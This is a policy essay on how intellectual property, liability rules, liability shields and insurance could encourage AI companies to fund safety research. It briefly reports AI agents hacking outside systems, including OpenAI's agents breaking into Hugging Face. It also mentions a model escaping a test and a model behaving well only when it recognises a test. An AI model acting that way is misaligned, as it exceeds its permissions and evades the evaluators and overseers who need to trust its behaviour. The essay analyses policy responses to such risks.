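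Copyright lasts long enough but doesn't cover the most valuable parts of a model. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work (Giella 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*), so a model's answers usually have no copyright. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that copyright also excludes model weights because they are functional, though companies still control them in other ways.

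Secrecy is one of those ways, but a company that suspects a rival of using its secrets needs evidence. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to reveal anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge reasoned that asking a new employee about past work is different from encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

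Opinions differ on how much AI companies can achieve through contracts. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn that these companies use their terms of use to acquire property rights and settle questions that lawmakers are still debating. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions. When they wrote, they had found no AI developer that had sought damages or a court order under them. Both papers could be right, since the terms may constrain ordinary customers but do little to stop a determined competitor. A competitor that finds a model's answers posted online may never have agreed to the terms.

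Congress would therefore probably have to create a new right before it could offer to extend one. The obvious candidate is a right to stop rivals from copying a model through its outputs, because this kind of copying can start on the day of release, while the model is still valuable.

### The law on copying through outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, isn't theft under current law because it doesn't copy the original model's code and the answers aren't protected by copyright. The companies complaining about distillation haven't claimed patent infringement either. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, agrees that copyright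 law is unlikely to prohibit distillation.

Copyright can stop a rival from training on text that people wrote. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a legal-research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database, though the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case. A company has a much weaker copyright claim to text that its model wrote.

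Trade secret law is less settled. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can read them. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, adds that trade secret law allows reverse engineering, so a buyer may study a product to learn how it works. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* presents the opposing argument that the secret lies in everything the model has learned, which the owner releases only through controlled access. An appeals court once accepted that mass collection of public insurance quotes could be theft of a secret database, but Sokhansanj notes that the case also involved alleged copying of code. Courts have not decided whether distillation violates the main federal trade secret statute, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray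 Areas*.

A company has a better case when the copier used false identities or got around an account block, because this might violate the federal law against computer hacking. The Supreme Court has interpreted that law narrowly, so breaking a website's terms of service generally doesn't violate it.

Congress is considering two bills on the copying of AI models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April, would impose sanctions and export controls on foreign copiers. It would affect very few people and companies, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. The other bill, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)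 define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). As described, neither bill would give an AI company a new exclusive right against American competitors.

In the meantime, companies are protecting themselves against copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic has also limited users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. A legal right would add less protection the better these defences work.

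A new property right in model outputs would also be awkward to defend. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, which needs no permission. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts this with the government's condemnation of Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. The Chinese companies' use of fraudulent accounts distinguishes the two cases, but it justifies a rule against fraud more than a property right in outputs.

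### Three designs

| | Licensed safety patents | Longer protection for safety studies | Voucher for a faster approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Arbel's proposal | Construction for analysis | Construction for analysis |
| Who pays | Rivals that use the method | Rivals that lose training data, and customers | Other applicants, who may wait longer |
| Who verifies | Patent office, then a court or agency | A government testing body, then courts | The agency that awards the voucher |
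| What earns the reward | A patented safety method | Finishing the requested studies | A safety method released free to everyone |
| Main risk | Rivals use the method secretly | Large companies gain most | Payment for work already done |

Nobody appears to have formally proposed the longer protection or the voucher for AI. Both adapt programmes that already exist for drugs.

### Patents that everyone can license

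Arbel argues that compulsory patent licences at modest royalties could give the inventor of a safety method a period of competitive advantage without slowing the method's spread. These aims conflict. If rivals can get a licence immediately, the inventor's only advantage is the royalty they pay, but making them wait leaves their models less safe in the meantime.

Suppose rivals earn $100 billion a year from their models and owe 0.1 percent of that as a royalty for using a patented method. If the method is useful for four years but the patent takes two years to be granted, the owner could collect royalties for only two years, or $200 million. If the owner can prove only a fifth of the use, it collects $40 million. That would pay for about ten days of Anthropic's safety compute, using the earlier rough estimate of $360 million a quarter.

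Outside auditors could make hidden use easier to detect. An auditor who checks a company's controls under the White House Accord could also report what royalties the company owes. But this would give companies a reason to hide their safety methods from auditors.

The patent office checks whether an invention is new, not whether it makes AI safer, so another body would have to decide which patents are subject to compulsory licensing. Companies would have a reason to label a valuable dual-purpose method as capability research, the reverse of the usual relabelling problem, because an ordinary patent would let them refuse to license it to rivals. Compulsory licensing would help safety methods spread, but on its own it pays inventors less than an ordinary patent does. It would need an added benefit, such as faster examination, to encourage companies to invent those methods.

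Royalties may also discourage companies from using a safety method. A patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together, could reduce this problem. Calvin and Leung suggested pools to promote ethical norms among AI developers. If each member paid the pool a fixed share of its revenue, it would owe nothing extra for using one more safety method. The pool could divide the money among inventors according to how useful their methods were, though members would still argue about usefulness.

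### The seat belt and the table saw

Arbel's main example of safety leadership is Volvo, which let rivals use its seat-belt design for free. In Arbel's account, Volvo's reward was a reputation for safety that helped it sell cars. Ford, by contrast, gained no competitive edge when it offered seat belts as a $9 option in 1956.

Volvo's decision to share the design freely removed one obstacle to the spread of the seat belt, but much of the remaining progress depended on laws. Federal law began to require belts in new American cars only in 1968, and in the early 1980s fewer than one in six Americans wore them. Use rose after states made it compulsory.

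The table saw shows what can happen when the inventor keeps the patent. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake that detects when skin touches the blade and stops the blade within about five milliseconds. Gass offered to license the brake to the large manufacturers for royalties of up to 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price. Ryobi came close to signing in 2002, but none of the large companies adopted the brake. They objected to the cost of redesigning their saws, and some feared that selling a safer saw would help people injured by their other models to sue. Gass and two partners founded SawStop, which began selling saws in 2004.

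In 2003 Gass asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require this kind of protection on all table saws. Competitors objected that such a rule would give SawStop a monopoly. SawStop later sued Bosch for introducing a saw that pulled the blade out of the way instead of jamming it. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of Bosch's saw. The safety commission proposed a mandatory standard that year but had not adopted one by the end of 2024. SawStop promised in 2024 to open an important patent to everyone if the standard took effect, but the manufacturers' association replied that SawStop's other patents would still be a barrier.

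The patents probably helped Gass start a company when nobody else would sell the brake. They also kept at least one competing safety system off the market and gave opponents of the standard a good argument. Compulsory licensing at a set royalty might have let the commission require the brake without creating a monopoly. This is the episode's strongest support for Arbel's design. But the episode can't show how many more saws would have had brakes without the patents, because manufacturers had other reasons to refuse.

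Table saws are also an imperfect comparison for AI. A competitor can buy a saw and take it apart, so SawStop could easily see how Bosch's system worked. Table saws also change slowly enough for a patent to matter for decades.

### Longer protection for requested studies

An AI version of paediatric exclusivity could start by giving a company a new right to stop others, for six months, from training competing models on a new model's outputs. The right would last six months longer if the company completed safety studies that a government body had requested in writing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might ask, for example, whether the model hides failed tasks from its users, or how long its weights would be safe from a team of skilled attackers. As with drugs for children, the company would earn the extension even if the results were bad.

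The extension's value would depend on the company's sales. Suppose copying costs companies 5 percent of their revenue, the right prevents a fifth of that loss, and the studies cost $20 million. A company that earns $10 billion in the extra six months would save $100 million and gain $80 million overall. One that earns $200 million would save only $2 million, so it would not do the studies, even if its model were just as dangerous.

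The large company also gains nothing from the extension if it has replaced the studied model within six months. Congress could let the extension cover newer models too, but then a study of an old model would earn protection for a new one that nobody had studied. The requested studies would therefore have to be quick, or cover methods that the company uses in successive models.

The government would also need to see the results, and ideally outsiders would too. Companies that rely on secrecy might object, because safety disclosures can conflict with trade secret protection, according to Mondaq. The programme could publish findings about a model's behaviour while keeping the training details confidential. Customers would then learn about the risks, but rivals would get less help building safer models.

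A right against distillation would also affect ordinary competition. Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil other companies' models, and Sokhansanj points out that small and open models often depend on the technique. Longer protection could therefore leave fewer companies able to compete. It would also make leading the market more valuable, which in Gan's model speeds up the race.

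American law would be hard to enforce against the foreign companies behind the largest reported copying campaigns. A sponsor of the October bill told CyberScoop that rivals can stay only six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. If that is right, stopping foreign copying would be worth a lot, but it would depend more on access controls and sanctions than on lawsuits.

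Such a right could improve safety directly if distillation spreads dangerous abilities while removing safeguards. Sokhansanj proposes that Congress wait to restrict distillation further until NIST's centre has studied whether this happens. The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported, compared with 13 million for MiniMax.

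### A voucher that companies can sell

Because AI products become obsolete quickly, extra time at the beginning of a product's life is worth more than extra time at the end. A voucher could provide that early time by speeding up a government decision. Cloud services, for example, need a security authorisation before most federal agencies can use them. If a product would earn $600 million a year from agencies until a newer product replaces it on a fixed date, authorising it three months sooner would add about $150 million in sales.

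A company or university could earn the voucher by releasing a proven safety method for anyone to use for free, then sell the voucher to the owner of an eligible product. The inventor would not need products of its own. This would reward the research without restricting use of the method, which neither a royalty nor a longer exclusive right can fully do.

The awarding agency would have to decide whether the method works and is new. The drug vouchers show that such a programme can easily reward old work, and AI companies have already published many safety methods. The agency could refuse vouchers for anything published before the programme began and award them only after independent researchers had repeated the results. A faster security review could create risks unless the agency hired more reviewers. If the voucher sped up permits for data centres instead, it could also speed up capability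 research.

Arbel's purchasing priority for companies that lead on safety is less suitable for sale. If those companies could sell it, an agency might favour a supplier that had done no safety research. Even without resale, the reward depends on the government's goodwill. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters to leading AI companies. The dispute also gives companies reason to doubt that a promised preference would survive a political disagreement.

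### Licences that impose conduct

Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed a different use of intellectual property in *Science* in 2023. Their plan would attach ethical conditions to licences for AI models and data, rather than reward companies for safety research. Anyone who built on the licensed material would have to pass the same conditions on to later users, as some open-source software licences already require. A trusted organisation could enforce the licences by suing violators, much as patent trolls make money by suing over patents they don't use.

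This could work faster than legislation, but only for developers who need the licensed material. A leading company that trains its own models could avoid it. The plan also needs rights that courts will enforce, and Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly doesn't cover model weights and outputs. Lawsuits might therefore restrain small developers, who can't afford a long case, more than the companies that build the most powerful models.

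### When exclusivity could be worth the delay

The case for exclusivity is strongest in AI security, especially hardware. A chip that keeps model weights encrypted while it uses them may take years to develop and stay useful for years afterwards. The patent owner can also buy a rival's chip and examine it for infringement. If the inventor is a specialised supplier that doesn't build AI models, it has a strong incentive to sell to all the companies that do. An AI developer with the same patent might prefer to keep the chip to itself and advertise better security than its competitors.

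The strongest objection to exclusivity is that safety methods do the most good when every competitor uses them. Suppose five companies each create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, and one of them invents a training method that halves its own risk. If only the inventor uses it, the total annual risk falls from about 5 percent to 4.5 percent. If all five use it, the risk falls to 2.5 percent, so keeping the method exclusive gives up four-fifths of the benefit.

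Exclusivity can still be worthwhile if the method stays useful for long enough. Over ten years, free use would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points a year, or 25 points in total. If the inventor had the method to itself for the first two years, the total would be 21 points. Exclusivity would then do more good if it raised the chance of the invention by more than about a fifth, for example from 50 to 65 percent. But if the method became obsolete after two years, the total would be 1 point with exclusivity and 5 with free use, so exclusivity would have to make the invention more than five times as likely to do more good.

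Most training methods for alignment are probably closer to the two-year case, and companies already have some reasons to share them. Calvin and Leung describe how Apple began publishing machine-learning research in 2017 because its secrecy had made it harder to recruit top researchers. They also report that broader patent rights in biotechnology brought in private investment in the 1990s but encouraged more secrecy. If exclusivity had the same effect on AI companies, it could pay for some new safety research while discouraging them from sharing methods they now give away.

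## Lawsuits and liability bills aimed at AI companies

No U.S. federal statute specifies when an AI company must pay for harm its models cause, so injured people rely mostly on state law. They can sue for negligence or product liability. For a product liability claim, they have to show that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was feasible or the company didn't warn users of a known danger.

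Both kinds of claim encourage companies to use existing safety methods more than to invent new ones. Once a rival has published a way to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a victim's lawyer can cite it as the safer design, but the lawyer has much less to cite if nobody has done the research.

A product liability claim also requires a product, and courts have long hesitated to treat words and ideas as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

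### The law in December 2026

So far, states have regulated the most powerful models mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois legislature also voted to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Such laws can help victims indirectly, because a company that ignores its own published safety framework gives plaintiffs good evidence of carelessness.

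The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. The six companies that signed it on September 29, 2026 agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
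3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by January 31, 2027. The accord could still matter in court because courts give weight to industry custom. A company that skips an audit all its rivals carry out may find it harder to defend itself.

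The European Union is about to make claims easier. In 2024 it updated its 1985 product liability rules, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The revised directive expressly covers software and AI. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for their financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

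Victims will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although a court can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In most countries a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge accessible at the time. A company therefore can't excuse itself by ignoring other people's research, but it has less reason to look for dangers that no research has yet revealed.

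A separate EU proposal from 2022 would have helped victims who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and presumed that a proven fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. Parliament can't revive the proposal alone, because only the Commission can formally propose such a law.

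Part of the dispute is about models that cause harm before anyone sells them. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. The revised directive applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not help the victims of a model that escapes from a test. One Green member wants a liability law that covers testing and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

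### What companies changed after being sued

The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI. Both companies soon made changes:

| Date | Change | Recent lawsuit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to a suicide hotline | Florida mother, same month | Product feature |
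| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families, same week | Product feature and training |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine family, a month earlier | Product feature |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains its model to respond better to users in distress | Raine family, two months earlier | Testing and training |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | More families, September | Restriction on use |

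The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered but doesn't prove that they caused the changes. In August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. OpenAI had also announced earlier in August that it was working with doctors on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, so the lawsuit can't have started that work, though it may have sped it up.

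Meta, which faced no comparable suicide lawsuit, provides a rough comparison. In August 2025, after press reports and a senator's inquiry, it began training its chatbots to avoid discussing self-harm with teenagers. If companies without such lawsuits made similar changes at the same time, publicity and political pressure may explain much of what the sued companies did. Publicity about the CT scanner accidents had a similar effect on medical-device makers.

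States have since begun to sue as well. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for different ages. It introduced its parental controls more than a year before the October suits, so those suits can't have caused them.

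Most of the changes were product features, which companies can add without new research. OpenAI's retraining in October 2025 comes closest to safety research. The company worked with more than 170 mental health professionals and reported that its model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unwanted responses in difficult conversations. It had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, an alignment problem that a pop-up can't solve. Character.AI also promised to fund a nonprofit laboratory to research the safety of AI entertainment.

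All this work addresses harm to identifiable users, whose families can present the conversations as evidence in court. The lawsuits give companies much less reason to study whether a future model might escape control, because no family can yet sue over such an escape.

### What earns a liability shield

Three bills would protect AI companies from some lawsuits in return for documents or a certificate. Each bill's effect on safety research depends on whether a company that has qualified for protection would still lower its expected legal costs by spending more on that research.

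The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would exempt developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its assessments. The bill went to the state senate's Assignments committee in February 2026, according to the legislature's record, *AI Model Safety* (2026). Illinois later enacted the audit and reporting law instead.

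The protocol must describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and security, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises ten tests and completes nine could lose its protection, while one that promises five and completes them would keep it. Developers could also qualify for protection by writing a similar protocol and either accepting the EU's code for general-purpose AI or letting a federal agency evaluate their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done much of this, so the bill might have required little new work from them.

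Once a company qualified for the bill's liability shield, it would save almost nothing in damages by making a critical harm less likely. Making an accident less severe could sometimes cost it money. Suppose a model acting alone destroys $1.5 billion of factory equipment because its developer was careless but not reckless. The shielded developer owes nothing. If better containment had limited the damage to $800 million, the accident would fall below the bill's threshold, and the factory owners could sue for the full amount under ordinary negligence law.

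The exception for recklessness preserves some incentive, but it can discourage research that looks for danger. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. A company that studies its model and finds a serious flaw must fix it or risk losing the liability shield, while a company that never looks knows of fewer risks it could be accused of ignoring. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Lawyers for the victims would want that kind of evidence to show recklessness under SB 3444.

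The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, covers everyday errors. It would make an AI developer immune from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it tested the model and where the model fails, and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It could leave trade secrets out of those instructions only if they were unrelated to safety. Reckless developers would get no protection. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

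The bill would give a developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new way for its product to fail. If the developer missed the deadline and that caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. It would have to disclose the flaw but not fix it. This should make known dangers more visible, though it also gives companies some reason not to look for new ones.

The RISE Act could still encourage safer products through the professionals who buy them. Suppose an AI system's errors cost a hospital $3 million a year in malpractice claims, and a better version would halve that. The hospital would pay up to $1.5 million more a year for the better version, even though its developer can't be sued. Studies of medical devices suggest that doctors' liability can influence inventors in this way. The published model cards would help hospitals tell which product is safer. This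 incentive doesn't extend to harm to people outside the professional's practice, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Under California's SB 813 (2025), the state would have authorised private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled that year. Later proposals call the certifiers "independent verification organisations". Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes protecting certified companies from liability when customers misuse their models.

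The effect on research depends on how much protection certification gives. Suppose a company would expect to pay $50 million in damages without certification, and a $5 million research project would reduce that to $40 million. If certification defeats every claim, the project saves the company nothing. If certification only creates a presumption that the company took reasonable care, and victims overcome the presumption in one case out of five, the project saves $2 million, which is less than it costs. In both cases, the company would do the research only if the certifier required it.

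A good certifier could keep raising its standard as research progressed, which a statute can't easily do. But developers would choose their certifier and probably pay it, so certifiers could attract clients by being lenient. The state would have to withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, ideally before an accident revealed the problem.

| Bill | What earns protection | Who judges it | Does more safety research still lower legal costs? |
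|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing a protocol and a report, and following the protocol | A court, after a disaster | Hardly, for the largest accidents |
| RISE Act | Publishing a model card and instructions, and updating them | A court, after an error | No for professional use, but buyers may pay for it |
| California SB 813 | A private certificate | A certifier the state has approved | Only if the certifier requires it or the defence is incomplete |

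### Making developers pay without proof of fault

Other proposals would increase liability. A U.S. Senate draft bill from Marsha Blackburn has sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers, and on unconscionable limits to liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill for legislators to adopt, goes further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026.

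The bill covers almost the same accidents as SB 3444 but reaches the opposite result. Developers of the most powerful models would be strictly liable for accidents that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which the institute argues they couldn't realistically do because only the companies have access to the evidence. The institute also compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, activities for which the law has long imposed strict liability.

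Suppose a $30 million project would lower the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing $50 million of expected harm. How much the company saves depends on how often victims could win:

| Rule | Assumed chance that victims win | Expected saving from the project |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, where they must prove recklessness | 2% | $1 million |
| Negligence | 25% | $12.5 million |
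| Strict liability, where they must prove only that the model caused the harm | 80% | $40 million |

Only strict liability makes the project worthwhile in this example. The chances are assumptions, but their order follows from what victims have to prove.

The model bill would also keep developers from shifting liability to others by voiding contracts that make business customers cover a developer's legal losses. If several developers had worked on a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A rich company that supplies a model to a small developer would have to pay the full amount if the small developer went bankrupt, so it would have good reason to study how to make safeguards survive further training.

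Developers who release a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable harm from any version others build. This might encourage research on models that are hard to adapt for dangerous uses. But because an open model often earns little directly, companies might instead stop releasing weights, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers.

### Punitive damages for warning signs

Strict liability cannot make a company pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests charging for that risk earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The award would reflect the danger the company created, not only the harm that occurred. In simplified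 form:

Punitive damages = (*P* × *H*) / *q*

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance (*P*) of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in harm (*H*), which is an expected harm of $100 million. The same weakness has a 2 percent chance (*q*) of causing a smaller, $50 million accident that leads to a lawsuit. Punitive damages of $5 billion for the smaller accident would cost the company $100 million in expectation, so it would take the catastrophe fully into account. No company could pay $10 trillion, but the richest AI companies could pay $5 billion.

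The proposal would direct research well only if preventing smaller accidents also helped prevent the catastrophe. If a company could hide the warning signs with a filter that catches minor failures, it would avoid punitive damages while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil would therefore concentrate the awards on accidents closely linked to the uninsurable risk. For example, punitive damages would be more appropriate when a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company than when it gives a customer bad travel advice.

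Courts would struggle to apply the formula. They would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error in *P* would change the award tenfold. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the example, a punitive award of nine times the ordinary damages would be $450 million, which would add only $9 million to the company's expected costs, less than a tenth of what Weil's approach requires.

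### Harm that nobody can pay for or trace

The main objection to relying on liability is that it deters little when the company can't pay or victims can't identify it. These problems compound each other. If a developer could pay only a twentieth of the damages, and investigators had a 10 percent chance of tracing the disaster to its model, preventive research would save the company, on average, half a percent of the research's value to society.

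Tracing a harm to a particular AI model could be very difficult. A group that made a biological weapon might have used three companies' models, an open model running on its own computer and ordinary textbooks. The Future of Life Institute's bill removes the need to prove a defect, but victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm. Liability may discourage companies from improving the records and hidden marks that let investigators trace a model's output, because that evidence could be used against the companies. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to keep such records.

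The objection is weaker for smaller disasters, because the richest AI companies could pay many times over for an accident at the model bill's $1 billion threshold. Strict liability could encourage research on preventing accidents that cause a few billion dollars in damage, and some of that research would also help prevent larger ones. Liability adds no incentive to prevent a disaster large enough to shut down the courts, beyond the developer's own wish to survive, as the models of AI races suggest.

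### Insurance between lawsuits and research

Insurance could turn a rare liability into a yearly bill. A company might ignore a 1 in 200 chance of a $10 billion judgment, but it would notice a $50 million premium. If its insurer could tell that a research project had made an accident less likely, the premium would fall and the research would pay for itself sooner. But insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident, so the net effect depends on how well the insurer monitors its customers.

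Trout, an employee of an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance that would apply to only a few leading developers and exclude routine accidents. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because then no outsider would have money at stake in judging the risk. Trout prefers a mutual, which the insured developers would own together.

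Insurers are more likely to fund shared research when there are fewer of them. Suppose five developers each pay $50 million a year for coverage, and a new safety method would cut each one's risk by a tenth. The method costs $30 million to develop and stays useful for two years. It would save each developer only $10 million in premiums over that time. If premiums stayed the same, an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in expected claims, so it would pay for the research. Five insurers covering one developer each would save only $10 million apiece, so none would pay for it alone.

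Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would do this well. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the history of cybersecurity, where insurers had trouble working out which precautions prevented attacks. Insurers lacked good data, attackers kept changing their methods, and companies often described their defences in questionnaires that nobody checked closely. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong in a breach, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. Liability can therefore deprive insurers and researchers of the information they need to prevent the next accident.

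AI insurers would face the same difficulties, probably more severely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones. Three providers also supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. A flaw in one model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time.

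Their solution is to test the systems directly. Insurers would base premiums partly on performance evaluations and simulated attacks, and could require a detailed technical report before paying a large claim. Insurers would also fund a shared research body modelled on the American insurers' institute that crash-tests cars. The proposal's contributors include employees of insurers, AI companies and universities, and several work at Trout's company. Such tests are more promising for detecting common failures than for detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

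Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently cover most AI-agent risk unintentionally, under general, professional and cyber policies that don't mention it or charge for it. As long as premiums don't reflect AI risk, owners of safer systems get no discount. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

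Insurers have begun excluding harm from generative AI from general liability coverage, which standard American policy forms have allowed since January 2026. An exclusion leaves a business to pay for its own AI accidents, so it may buy a safer model or delay using AI. But the insurer also loses its reason to study the risk. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) calls insurance a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. Insurers have little basis for pricing coverage until courts or legislators settle what AI companies owe.

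Even the plan for a better insurance market leaves a gap where developers' safety research matters most. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, because many claims could arrive at once. They suggest covering disasters separately, through arrangements such as a mutual for developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support. A government guarantee would make coverage easier to sell. But if developers didn't pay for it according to their risk, safety research wouldn't lower what they pay, and insurance would no longer give them a reason to do it.
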